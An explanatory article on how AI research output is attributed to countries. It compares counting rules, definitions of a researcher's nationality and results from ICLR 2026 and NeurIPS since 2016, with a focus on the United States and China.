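# AI researchers by country: the United States, China and others in machine-learning and NLP authorship since the 2010s

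## What it means to count research by country

Counts of artificial intelligence (AI) research by country estimate each country's share of the world's work in the field. Most take the published papers from a conference or database and count the countries of the institutions listed under the authors' names. Others trace where authors studied and where they work now. Much of the interest in these counts comes from the rivalry between the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, used such data to ask whether the United States was training researchers who would go home and build AI for China.

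American institutions led the field's selective conferences through the 2010s. Several counts now put China first.

How far a reader should trust a comparison of Chinese and American research depends on what was counted and how each paper or person was assigned to a country. A hypothetical researcher might have a first degree from Beijing, a doctorate from Pittsburgh and a job in the Seattle office of a Chinese technology firm. Depending on the definition, she would count toward China, the United States or both, and some counts would leave her out.

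### How AI research gets published

Most sciences publish their important results in journals. Computer science, which includes AI, is the only field in which conference papers play a central role, according to a German Research Foundation report cited in *Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues, 2026). Authors submit a finished paper by a fixed date, other researchers review it, and the conference publishes the papers it accepts. Only some of these later become longer journal articles, as *A Guide for New Program Committee Members at Theoretical Computer Science Conferences* (2021) explains. Computer scientists like this system because the timetable is predictable and because companies send people to see a year's best work in one place.

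The venues that matter most are selective conferences, which accept a minority of the papers they review. The usual example is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, held annually since 1987. About three reviewers read each submission, an area chair weighs their scores and arguments, and more senior chairs settle disputed cases. In 2025 the main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions reached 30,709 in 2026.

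Most accepted papers are presented as posters. The conference chairs select a smaller group as "spotlights" and a handful as talks, called orals. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 4,515 posters, 683 spotlights and 77 orals. Analysts often use the orals to identify the field's top researchers. In its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, used the researchers behind the NeurIPS 2022 orals as a proxy for the "most elite" researchers.

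Acceptance is a rough measure of a paper's quality, and selection for a talk is a rougher one. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of submissions to two separate committees, and the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted (recounted in Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*). This randomness has little effect on a comparison between two countries with a thousand papers each, provided it affects both equally. It matters much more for highlighted papers, because there are so few of them. The 2021 committees each picked 25 to 29 papers for a spotlight or a talk, and they agreed on three. A country's share of the talks therefore depends on a small number of papers, and different chairs would probably have picked others.

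Growth in submissions makes it harder to compare years. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) reviewed 4,833 papers for 2023 and 40,458 for 2027. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates, from simulations fitted to the reviewers' scores, that a new set of reviewers would choose 56% of the accepted papers again in 2023 but only 47% in 2027. Acceptance has therefore become weaker evidence of good work, whichever country a paper comes from.

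The field still has journals, but they use conferences to reach a wider audience. NeurIPS (2026) gave poster space this year to 88 papers that three journals had already accepted, so that more people would notice them.

National rules also affect where scientists send their work. Hungarian doctoral schools and grant panels have mostly rewarded journal papers, and Tapolcai and colleagues argue that this puts young Hungarians who want an international career in a difficult position. They add that China and other Asian countries began to recognise top conferences only in the past decade. If so, part of China's rise at these conferences may be work that Chinese scientists would once have sent to journals. Counting conference papers alone cannot separate this shift from real growth in research.

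Authors aiming at NeurIPS 2026 had to submit by 6 May and learned the result on 24 September, for a meeting in December. In the meantime, most put their paper on a public server such as arXiv, where people can read it before the conference. This version is called a preprint, meaning that no journal or conference has yet approved it. *Position* (2025), a critique of the conference system, describes it as common for work to be out of date by the time its authors present it. Anyone counting papers may therefore find the newest ones listed in a database for some time with no venue.

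Paper counts miss unpublished work, so they understate the countries where companies do research without publishing it, above all the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 to industry, but companies wrote only 11.5% of the AI papers of 2024 for which the authors' institutions are known. Firms released 80 of those 95 models without the code used to train them, and for several of the largest, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not disclose the size of the model or of its training data. A researcher who spends two years on her employer's flagship model drops out of every count of papers if the firm publishes nothing about it, though it may be the most important work of her career.

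### Three bodies of literature

The first group of papers comes from the general machine-learning conferences: NeurIPS, ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). These papers cover methods computers use to learn from data of any kind.

Natural language processing (NLP), also called computational linguistics, studies how computers handle human language. The Association for Computational Linguistics runs the main NLP conferences, including its annual meeting, ACL, and another large conference, EMNLP. Because the leading AI systems are now language models, the NLP and machine-learning communities overlap heavily. Tapolcai and colleagues place all five conferences in the top class of the CORE ranking, an Australian list that many universities use to grade computer-science venues. That class holds about 6% of the field's conference papers.

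The third body is far larger. A bibliographic index is a database of publications with their authors, institutions and citations. The best known are OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science, which cover all of science. Stanford HAI takes its papers from OpenAlex and uses a program to decide, mainly from titles and abstracts, which of them concern AI. It found about 258,000 for 2024, roughly 124,000 of them in journals and 62,000 at conferences. A celebrated NeurIPS paper and a routine application of an old method in a minor journal each count as one. The index's main strength is that it includes the many engineers and applied scientists who never submit to NeurIPS, but it covers only publications in English and many of its records lack a usable institution. Scopus and Web of Science began to index conference proceedings only around the mid-2000s, according to *Author-Based Analysis of Conference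 versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* (2018), so part of the growth in a long series from either can come from added coverage.

The choice between these literatures affects the result. MacroPolo observed that China's share of AI research tends to be much larger in citation-based studies, especially those that include more than 100,000 papers and require few citations per paper. This was one reason its staff preferred to use a single selective conference. Someone who cares about the breadth of a country's research base could reasonably prefer the index.

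### Papers, authorships, people and citations

Suppose Lin, a researcher in Seattle, publishes three papers at one conference, each with four colleagues in Beijing. The three papers have fifteen authorships (one for each name on each paper). Three of those are Lin's, but a count of researchers includes her once. Anyone counting papers by country must also decide how to divide the credit for joint work between the United States and China, and the choice can change how countries rank.

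A country's share of authorships depends on the size of its research teams as well as the number of papers they write. If Chinese teams are larger on average than American ones, China will have a larger share of authorships than of papers without having done any more research. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, reports 5,823 papers and 25,677 authors for NeurIPS 2025, or 4.4 authors per paper. The paper total exceeds the main track's 5,290; the conference also has tracks for datasets and benchmarks and for position papers, which only some counts include.

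Counting people takes the most labour. Someone has to work out whether two papers by authors of the same name come from one researcher or two, which is difficult with common Chinese surnames, and then look up each career. MacroPolo's staff did this by hand from LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources, so they covered only a random sample of papers. Commercial databases of researchers are larger but can have large gaps. Stanford HAI's tally of AI authors and inventors, which puts the United States far ahead, comes from a company called Zeki, whose data exclude China. The tally therefore cannot support the HAI report's claim that the United States has more AI talent than any other country.

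Citation counts measure how often later papers refer to a given one, whereas acceptance reflects only what a few reviewers thought of it before anyone had used it. MacroPolo nevertheless distrusted citation counts. Survey articles are often cited for convenience, a paper on a narrow topic may be cited because it is the only one available, and some groups of authors agree to cite each other. Citations also take time to accumulate, and authors tend to cite work from their own country more than that country's share of the literature would predict.

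Interactions with research include citing a paper, writing one together, starring a project on GitHub, where programmers share code, and downloading a model from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Stars and downloads appear quickly and capture users who never write papers. But Chinese programmers often share code on the domestic sites Gitee and GitCode. Stanford HAI does not cover these sites and warns that its figures probably understate China's part in open-source AI.

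### Whose researcher?

Six definitions are in use or in common talk, and Lin's country changes with them.

| Definition | What settles it | Lin's country |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation country | The institution she names on a paper | United States |
| Country of origin | Where she took her first degree | China |
| Graduate training | Where she took her highest degree | United States |
| Nationality | Her passport | Unknown |
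| Employer's headquarters | Where her firm has its head office | China |
| Career history | Every institution she has worked or studied at | Both |

Affiliation country is the most common measure because affiliations are printed on the paper. It does not take nationality into account, and it can be ambiguous. If Lin writes only the name of her firm and leaves out the Seattle address, a program that looks up the firm may well place her in China. If she also holds a visiting post at a Beijing university and lists both affiliations, OpenAlex records both countries, and Stanford HAI's counting rule credits the paper to each. MacroPolo would instead have used the email address on the paper. When a paper names no institution, OpenAlex may infer one from the author's recent publications, so a colleague of Lin's who moved from Beijing to Seattle last month could still appear as a researcher in China.

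Studies of talent classify researchers by country of origin. Carnegie Endowment's 2026 study defines Chinese-origin researchers as those with an undergraduate degree from China, and its 2025 article calls that degree "a rough proxy for country of origin". The proxy works because most people go to university in the country where they grew up. It misclassifies a Malaysian who earned an undergraduate degree in Beijing as Chinese, and someone from Shanghai who went to college in the United States as American.

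Published counts seldom measure nationality, though many readers assume they do. Papers and most CVs do not state it. Lin may hold a Chinese passport or have become an American citizen years ago. Loose wording adds to the confusion. For example, MacroPolo's first analysis of NeurIPS authors (2019) referred to "Chinese-born researchers", which suggests that it recorded birthplaces.

The employer's headquarters matters to anyone asking who will own the results. MacroPolo recorded it separately from the place of work. Its example was a Tencent researcher in the United States, whom it counted under the United States by workplace and under China by headquarters. Lin's case is the same. Conversely, an engineer at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory works in China, but their discoveries belong to an American company.

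The Hoover Institution (2026) studied DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, by collecting every affiliation ever held by the 356 researchers credited on the firm's seven main papers. It found that more than half had never had an affiliation outside China. This method shows how much a country's researchers have relied on training abroad, which a count at a single point in time misses. It would classify Lin as having foreign experience, along with a classmate who earned the same doctorate and then went home.

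The choice of definition can greatly change a small country's count. Tapolcai and colleagues traced computer scientists who had published under Hungarian affiliations and graded them by their conference papers. Of the 56 in the highest grade, 43 now work abroad. Hungary looks minor when researchers are counted by current affiliation, which leaves out the strong researchers it produced who then left.

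Counts differ in how they group countries and territories. MacroPolo counted Hong Kong as part of China, while Stanford HAI's charts of leading models and most-cited papers show the two separately. MacroPolo also kept the United Kingdom apart from Europe and put Russia in Asia. Shares for China or Europe may therefore not be comparable between counts, because one may include Hong Kong or Britain and another may not.

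## ICLR 2026: one set of papers, three rankings

In May 2026 a chart of that year's ICLR papers spread across social media because it showed Chinese universities far ahead of American ones. Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a Ukrainian computer scientist and AI technical lead at Seattle Children's Hospital, made it from the more than 5,000 papers accepted for ICLR's April meeting in Rio de Janeiro. He took the authors' institutions from the papers. His dataset is on GitHub.

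Lopushanskyy counted the papers in three ways, and the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* reported the results. For the chart he used full counting, which gives every institution one point for each paper it appears on. Among the 50 institutions with the most points, mainland China had about 44% of the total, the United States about 32% and Hong Kong 7.7%. For a second ranking he credited each paper only to its first author's institution. Tsinghua University in Beijing led this one, with 174 papers, and the next three places also went to mainland universities: Zhejiang, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Peking. The newspaper gave no country totals for this ranking. Finally, he split the credit for each paper among its institutions. This put the United States slightly ahead, with 28.3% of the total to mainland China's 28.1%, a gap of about eleven papers.

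### Full, first-author and fractional counting

Each rule turns the names on a paper into points for countries. Write a(p, c) for the number of authors on paper p who work in country c, and n(p) for the number of all its authors. Write i(p, c) for the number of institutions on the paper that are in country c, and m(p) for the number of all its institutions. A country's score is a sum (Σ) over all the papers:

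- Full counting: Σ (1 if a(p, c) is at least 1, otherwise 0)
- First-author counting: Σ (1 if the first author of p works in c, otherwise 0)
- Fractional counting by author: Σ a(p, c) / n(p)
- Fractional counting by institution: Σ i(p, c) / m(p)

Here are three papers as an example. Paper 1 has two authors from Tsinghua followed by one from Stanford. Paper 2 has four authors, all from Stanford. Paper 3 has a first author from Tsinghua and two other authors, one from Oxford and one from Stanford.

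Stanford appears on all three papers, so full counting gives the United States 3 points, China 2 (papers 1 and 3) and Britain 1. First-author counting puts China ahead of the United States, 2 to 1, because a Tsinghua researcher is listed first on papers 1 and 3. Splitting each paper by author gives the United States 1.67 points (one-third of paper 1, all of paper 2 and one-third of paper 3) and China 1 (two-thirds of paper 1 and one-third of paper 3). Splitting by institution changes only paper 1, where Tsinghua and Stanford get half each although Tsinghua supplied two of the three authors.

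| Rule | China | United States | Britain | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| First-author | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Fractional, by author | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Fractional, by institution | 0.83 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 3 |

The full counts add up to six points for three papers. According to *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), critics of full counting often object that the countries' publications sum to more than the world's output. In *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, Sallan (2026) counted 504 papers from that conference and gave each contributing country one point per paper. The total was 780 points, so the countries' shares of the papers would add up to about 155%. When an article reports that a country "had" some percentage of a conference, it is worth checking whether all the countries' percentages could sum to 100%.

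Full counting measures how many papers a country had any part in, so a country gets the same credit for one author out of twenty as for all twenty.

First-author counting better reflects who led the work. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) explains that the first author is often the most important contributor. In machine learning this is usually the doctoral student or junior researcher who did most of the experiments, while the supervisor is listed last. But many papers mark two or three people as equal contributors, and first-author counting credits only the one listed first. First-author counts can also be much lower than full counts. Tsinghua appears on 332 of the ICLR papers but has the first author on only 174.

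Fractional counting is the natural choice for estimating a country's share of the field's output, since every paper counts once however many people wrote it. But it assumes that every author, or every institution, contributed equally. It also tends to lower the standing of countries whose researchers often write with foreigners. *India's rank and global share in scientific research* (2020) used a report by the US National Science Foundation to recalculate the 2016 output of 20 countries across all the sciences. By full counting, Britain was third, with 161,910 publications, and India fifth. Under fractional counting, India moved up to third. Russia, South Korea and Brazil also did better, while Britain, France, Canada and Australia did worse.

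These are only the most common rules. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) argues that the usual choice between "full" and "fractional" counting is too simple to cover all the methods in use. One example is Lopushanskyy's chart, which used full counting for institutions and then added up their points by country. Suppose a fourth paper has one author each from Tsinghua, Peking University and Stanford. Sallan would give China one point for taking part, while Lopushanskyy's chart would give it two, one for each Chinese university. Splitting a single point by author or institution would give China two-thirds, and splitting it equally between the two countries would give it half.

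Adding up institutions this way gives a paper with six institutions six times the weight of a paper with one. China does better under this rule than under fractional counting if papers with more institutions also tend to have a larger share of Chinese ones. This probably explains part of the difference at ICLR, but the two published results don't show how much, because the full count covered only 50 institutions and the fractional count was not limited to 50.

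The choice of rule matters most when two countries are close, and less for the direction of change over the years. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026), a study of innovative papers, compares five rules: crediting the country of the first author, the last author or the corresponding author (who handles letters about the paper), crediting every country on the paper, and counting only papers whose authors all worked in one country. Under all five, China's share of work in emerging areas rose and the Western share fell.

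### Posters, talks and impossible totals

AI World, a European project that maps AI research, published a second analysis of the conference, *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026), while the meeting was under way. It separated the posters from the much smaller number of papers that ICLR chose for talks. Chinese institutions had about 40% of the affiliations on posters and about 30% of those on talks, while American institutions had about 30% on posters and about 40% on talks. AI World had found a similar pattern at NeurIPS 2025.

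The unit here is an affiliation on a paper. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), which presents AI World's NeurIPS analysis, counts each distinct affiliation once per paper, so an author with both a university post and a company job could add two. AI World's headline goes further than this method allows. China's 40% share of affiliations makes it the largest contributor, but does not show that Chinese institutions wrote most of the papers.

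Chinese websites then reposted the underlying numbers and called them papers. SuanNi's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026* gives Chinese institutions "5,000 papers", American ones 3,785, European ones 1,594 and everyone else 2,192. These add up to 12,571 papers, but the conference accepted 5,357, according to its fact sheet (ICLR, 2026). Data Party THU's *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers* credits the United States with 222 "oral papers" and China with 158, a total of 380, but ICLR held only 224 oral presentations.

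Read as affiliations, the same figures are usable, and they match AI World's rounded percentages.

| Institutions in | Affiliations on posters | Affiliations on talks | Talks as a share of the region's affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,842 | 158 | 3.2% |
| United States | 3,563 | 222 | 5.9% |
| Europe | 1,509 | 85 | 5.3% |
| Elsewhere | 2,108 | 84 | 3.8% |

An American affiliation was nearly twice as likely as a Chinese one to be on a paper chosen for a talk. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If each of the 224 talks had been an independent draw with a 40% probability of being Chinese, China's share would typically have varied by about three percentage points, but it was eleven points below 40%. So ICLR's organizers, on average, preferred papers with American institutions on them. They preferred papers with European institutions almost as much, a result that the usual account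 of an American lead in quality and a Chinese lead in quantity tends to omit.

It is harder to say how much better those papers were, because the reviewers' scores overlap heavily. Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* lists an average score of 6.39 for the ICLR 2026 papers chosen for talks and 5.35 for posters, but at least one talk scored 4.0, well below the typical poster, and at least one poster scored 8.5, above every talk. Something besides the scores went into the selection. The chairs may have preferred certain topics, or been influenced by reputation, since a chair may recognise a famous laboratory's work from its preprint.

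Reviewing for this conference was also unusually disorderly. According to ICLR's (2026) retrospective on its review process, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, and released the names of authors and reviewers for a large part of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers reset every score to what it had been before the authors replied and gave each submission a new area chair, who had to guess how the discussion would have ended. They later found that acceptances followed the reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years. That is reassuring about which papers were accepted, but the finding does not cover which were chosen for talks.

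The rate also varied widely within China. Tsinghua had more talks than any other institution in the world, and 19 of its 331 affiliations were on talks, or 5.7%, almost exactly the American rate. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had 13 out of 124, or over 10%, while Alibaba, with slightly more papers than ByteDance, had 6. The rate for all Chinese institutions other than Tsinghua was 3.0%. China's lower overall rate therefore comes from the long list of institutions below its best ones, many of which have only recently begun to publish at these conferences in any number.

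AI World also pointed to ICLR's three outstanding paper awards. Two went to work from American institutions and one to a European collaboration, but three papers are far too few for a comparison between countries.

### Fifty institutions or all of them

Lopushanskyy's best-known figures describe only the top 50 institutions, and some readers missed this. Social-media users added Hong Kong's 7.7% to mainland China's 44% and concluded that China had more than half of all the papers at the conference. It had more than half of the points belonging to the 50 largest contributors. (The percentages cannot be shares of the 50 institutions themselves, as 7.7% of 50 is not a whole number.)

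A cut-off like this favours countries that concentrate research in a few very large universities. If one country has five universities with 100 papers each and another has fifty with 10 each, both have produced 500 papers, but a chart of the top five institutions would include only the first country.

Most of the world also had a smaller share of ICLR in a ranking limited to the top institutions. Institutions outside mainland China, Hong Kong and the United States had about 16% of the points in Lopushanskyy's top 50. Europe and the other regions together have 30% in AI World's figures, which do not appear to be limited to a set number of institutions. The American share is similar in both, at 32% in the top 50 and 30% in AI World's figures. China's share, including Hong Kong, falls from 52% to 40%. This assumes that AI World also counts Hong Kong as Chinese, which seems safe because Data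 Party THU's list of Chinese institutions with talks includes the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two analysts read the papers, but one would expect a top-50 cutoff to shift the shares in this direction because it leaves out small contributors.

Identifying a paper's country is error-prone. Sallan noticed that some affiliations in Lopushanskyy's data are just "Department of Computer Science", with no university or country, and end up under "Other". *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a much larger collection, where "Jordan" may be a country or somebody's name, and "Georgia" a country or an American state. It looked first at the authors' email addresses, and placed 92% of papers using those or the text above the abstract. When the United States leads by eleven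 papers, a few dozen misplaced affiliations could change the order.

Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* covers all 19,809 submissions, not just accepted papers, and lists 11,395 for China and 5,251 for the United States. These figures can't be reliably combined with the counts of accepted papers to compare rejection rates, because Paper Copilot does not state what unit it counts. Its top eight countries alone add up to more than the number of submissions, so some papers must count for several countries. Tsinghua has 702 submissions in Paper Copilot's list and 332 accepted papers in Lopushanskyy's, which would give it an acceptance rate of 47%, compared with 27% for the whole conference. Tsinghua's papers may well do better than average, but much of the difference is probably because the two lists assign papers to Tsinghua differently.

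### Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan

The international standard for country codes has separate entries for China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so analysts who use it have to decide whether to combine any of them. Sallan and Lopushanskyy counted Hong Kong separately. Other analysts don't explain what they did. Paper Copilot's list of countries for ICLR 2026 has no line for Hong Kong, although the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology alone has 482 submissions, more than all of Germany. Paper Copilot presumably counted them under China.

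Whether to include Hong Kong in China's total depends on the purpose of the count. Hong Kong is part of China, and anyone estimating the research that Beijing could call on would include it. Someone comparing university systems has good reason to leave it out, because Hong Kong funds and runs its universities separately and recruits heavily from abroad. Macau has the same status, but it has so few universities that including it rarely changes a result. Taiwan has its own government and science budget, and Beijing cannot direct its laboratories, so adding its papers to China's would reflect sovereignty claims more than research capacity.

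Even when Hong Kong is counted separately from mainland China, some papers are hard to place. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology opened a campus in Guangzhou, on the mainland, in 2022, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong has one in Shenzhen, also on the mainland. A program that matches on the university's name will count researchers at both campuses as being in Hong Kong.

Adding the full-count totals for China and Hong Kong would count some papers twice, because a paper with authors in Beijing and Hong Kong gives one point to each, while a merged China should get only one. Fractional shares can be added without double counting. The South China Morning Post gave no fractional share for Hong Kong at ICLR 2026, but a share of more than 0.2% would put a merged China ahead of the United States. Hong Kong had 7.7% of the points among the top 50 institutions, so its fractional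 share is almost certainly above 0.2%, and the United States leads the third ranking only if Hong Kong is counted separately.

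## NeurIPS: the American lead of the 2010s and its end

NeurIPS is the best conference for dating the end of the American lead, because analysts have counted its authors by country for most of the past decade. In 2016 American institutions had about ten times as many NeurIPS authorships as Chinese institutions. By 2024 the two countries were level, and in 2025 China led on most counts but not all.

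The conference grew rapidly in the meantime. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, report that the first meeting, in Denver in 1987, drew about 600 scientists and had 90 papers. Attendance was 1,354 in 2010, according to the fact sheet that NeurIPS (2025) issued for last year's meeting. The conference accepted 360 papers in 2013 and 568 in 2016, according to Paper Copilot's *NIPS Statistics*, and 7,896 for the main track in 2026. Because the conference grew so fast, the United States lost its lead even though it wrote more papers every year.

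### The American lead

The clearest evidence for the early 2010s comes from other parts of the field. Economists at the University of Toronto found that 41% of authors at the 2012 conference of the AAAI, an American society that covers all of AI, were from the United States and 10% were Chinese. By 2017 the shares were 34% and 23%, as Quartz's *China is the rising artificial intelligence power* reported. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that China produced half as many of the most-cited 5% of AI publications as the United States in 2010 and the same number in 2019.

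China caught up with the United States much later at NeurIPS than at the AAAI conference. In 2017 it had about two-thirds as many authors as the United States at AAAI, but only about an eighth as many at NeurIPS.

The longest NeurIPS series comes from Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics and has a page for each year, such as its *NIPS 2016 Venue Overview*. (NIPS was the conference's abbreviation until 2018.) Each page lists the eight leading countries. The unit is probably authorships, since the numbers far exceed the number of papers. A second series comes from The Economist, the British weekly, which used Paper Copilot's data to credit each paper to the country where its first author works. The 2021 ranking in the table is from Zavrel (2021), in *Who is leading the AI talent and technology race?*

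| Year | Unit and counting rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authorships | 1,019 | 104 |
| 2016 | First authors, by rank | 1st | 4th |
| 2017 | Authorships | 1,387 | 175 |
| 2018 | Authorships | 1,977 | 546 |
| 2019 | Authorships | 2,992 | 728 |
| 2019 | First authors, by rank | 1st | Behind Britain |
| 2021 | Papers (rule unknown), by rank | 1st | 2nd |
| 2024 | Authorships | 6,952 | 6,954 |
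| 2025 | Authorships | 9,058 | 12,046 |
| 2025 | First authors | 1,810 | 2,152 |
| 2025 | Papers, full counting | about 2,450 | about 2,370 |
| 2025 | Share of all researchers | 32% | 37% |

American authorships rose about ninefold between 2016 and 2025, and so did the number of accepted papers. Chinese authorships rose more than a hundredfold. Among the eight leading countries, the American share of authorships fell from 64% to 35%, while China's rose from 7% to 46%.

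For every 100 American authorships, China had 10 in 2016, 28 in 2018, 24 in 2019 and 100 in 2024. In Zavrel's ranking for 2021, the United States was still far ahead, but China's papers had increased by 63% in a year when the conference grew by 22%. Papers from Germany, Singapore and the Netherlands increased even faster than China's, and those from Canada and South Korea increased by at least 50%. For so many countries to outpace the conference, either American papers must have increased much more slowly or more papers must have had authors in several countries, but Zavrel's figures do not show which.

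*Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), by the think tank MacroPolo, covers all 113 authors credited on talks at the 2018 conference. Ten had grown up in China, judging by where they went to school or university, and all ten worked at American institutions or were about to join one. Jeffrey Ding had found a similar pattern in the 2017 talks, where 14% of the authors were of Chinese origin but only 1% worked at a Chinese institution.

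For the other papers, MacroPolo used a random sample of 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames to estimate that about 955 of the 3,824 authors were of Chinese origin. An estimated third of the 955 worked at Chinese institutions, or about 315 people and 8% of all authors. The one-third estimate is based on about sixty people, so its margin of error is roughly twelve percentage points either way.

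Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2018 Venue Overview* lists 546 authorships for China, which would be 14% of MacroPolo's total. Sampling error probably can't explain the gap between that and MacroPolo's 8%. Some of the gap arises because MacroPolo went by the employer's headquarters in this study, not the place of work, so it counted Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as American. The 8% also leaves out anyone at a Chinese institution who came from another country.

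China rises later in the first-author series than in the authorship series. In 2016 it ranked fourth by first authors, behind the United States, Britain and France, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that reprinted The Economist's chart. By authorships it was already third that year, but only eight ahead of France. The two series differed much more in 2019. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2019 Venue Overview* lists 728 authorships for China and 436 for Britain, yet Britain still had more first authors. Many of the Chinese authorships must therefore have been on papers led by someone in another country. Researchers in China seem to have joined NeurIPS papers for some years before they led them in large numbers.

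In 2016, American institutions had almost the same share of authorships at ICML, the other conference in this comparison, as at NeurIPS. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2016 Venue Overview* lists 619 authorships for the United States, 105 for Britain, 63 for France and 48 for China. American institutions had 63% of the total for the eight leading countries, and Chinese institutions had 5%.

Rankings of institutions suggest that the United States still led at ICML in 2020. Gleb Chuvpilo, an investor, ranked organisations by their papers at NeurIPS and ICML, using fractional credit. ActuIA's *AI Research Rankings 2019* (2019) reports that his top four for 2019, based on about 2,200 papers at the two conferences, were Google, Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. His ICML 2020 ranking, reproduced in Safire's *Machine Learning Conference Representation by U.S. Entities* (2020), puts American organisations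 in the first seven places, with Google first at 92.2 papers.

In 2016 the eight institutions with the most authorships at NeurIPS were all American. In 2024 four were American and four Chinese, with Google first, according to Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2024 Venue Overview*. In 2025 Google was the only American institution left in the top eight, in third place behind Tsinghua and Peking University. The other five were Shanghai Jiao Tong, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the University of Science and Technology of China, Zhejiang and the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

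Paper Copilot's count for Google fell from 677 to 550 in a year when the conference grew by about 30%. Google may be publishing less, or the drop could come from how Paper Copilot groups the names of Google's laboratories. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites AI World's ranking for the same conference, which puts Tsinghua first and Google second.

### Who came first in 2025

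China had 37% of the first authors at NeurIPS 2025 and the United States 31%. South Korea was third with 244 papers, followed by Britain with 230 and Germany with 210. The Economist reported that 2025 was the first year in which more papers had lead authors in China than in either the United States or Europe.

The magazine separately estimated that 37% of all researchers at the conference worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, nearly the same shares as among first authors. China's lead in authorships was wider, with a third more than the United States. China was also ahead in AI World's count of affiliations. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) compared that conference with the previous one and found that China had become the largest contributor and was growing faster than any other region.

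Full counting reverses the order and puts the United States ahead of China, by about 2,450 papers to 2,370. Here it gives a country one point for each paper with at least one author there. Lopushanskyy's full count for ICLR 2026 favoured China, but it gave points to institutions rather than countries.

China has a third more authorships than the United States despite appearing on slightly fewer papers. Papers with any Chinese participation average about five authors in China, while papers with any American participation average under four in the United States. Large teams in China would produce this difference, and so would papers on which one or two Americans join a mostly foreign group.

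American authors were on about 2,450 papers and were first on 1,810 of them, so the first author was elsewhere on about 640, or about a quarter of the American total. The same subtraction for China leaves about 220, under a tenth of the Chinese total. If these figures are right, joint Chinese-American papers have a first author in China much more often than in the United States.

The two counts in this subtraction cover different sets of papers. The Economist's chart has 5,763 first authors, while Paper Copilot has 5,275 accepted papers. If the full count includes only the 5,275, The Economist's numbers should be reduced in proportion before the subtraction, which leaves about 790 papers for the United States and 400 for China. The American remainder is then about twice the Chinese one instead of three times. The two counts may also treat authors who list two countries differently, and the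 totals alone are not enough to correct for that. It is fairly safe to say that American authors joined papers led from abroad more often than Chinese authors did, but how much more often is uncertain.

The figures also depend on how Hong Kong is counted. The Economist's chart has no separate line for Hong Kong or Taiwan, and Paper Copilot seems to count Hong Kong under China, as it does for ICLR.

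Excluding Hong Kong from China's total would reduce the Chinese lead but probably not remove it. China was 342 first authors ahead, so the United States would come first only if Hong Kong had more than 342. South Korea, in third place, had only 244. The lead is much smaller in full counting, where excluding Hong Kong would help the United States further.

The Economist warned that NeurIPS may not represent the whole field. Researchers in China may have stronger reasons to publish at the conference, for example to win promotion, and many leading American researchers work in laboratories that publish little. Both would make China's lead at NeurIPS larger than its lead in research.

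The magazine also forecast that, if the trend of the past decade continues, top researchers working in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028. That would require the ratio between them to rise by about 20% a year. The ratio of Chinese to American authorships rose by about a third a year between 2019 and 2025, so the forecast is reasonable as an extrapolation. But China grew fastest from a very small base, and part of that growth may have come from a one-time switch by scientists from journals to conferences.

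### How many papers there were

There are at least four published totals for the number of papers at NeurIPS 2025. The Carnegie Endowment counts 5,823, compared with 5,290 in the main track, so its total presumably includes the two smaller tracks, which had their own chairs and criteria.

Paper Copilot's figure of 5,526 combines 5,275 accepted papers and 251 rejected ones. It includes rejected papers because the site's score statistics cover submissions whose authors agreed to make them public, according to the notes to Paper Copilot's *NIPS Statistics*. The accepted count is close to the main track's 5,290, and a few withdrawn papers would account for the difference.

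The Economist's chart covers 5,763 first authors, too many for the main track alone, so it must include at least one other track. Its count is 60 lower than Carnegie's total.

These differences are small next to the growth since 2016, but they can shift a share by several points. China's 2,152 first authors are 37% of The Economist's total. Dividing 2,152 by the official count of 5,290 papers would inflate the share to 41%, because the numerator covers three tracks and the denominator only one.

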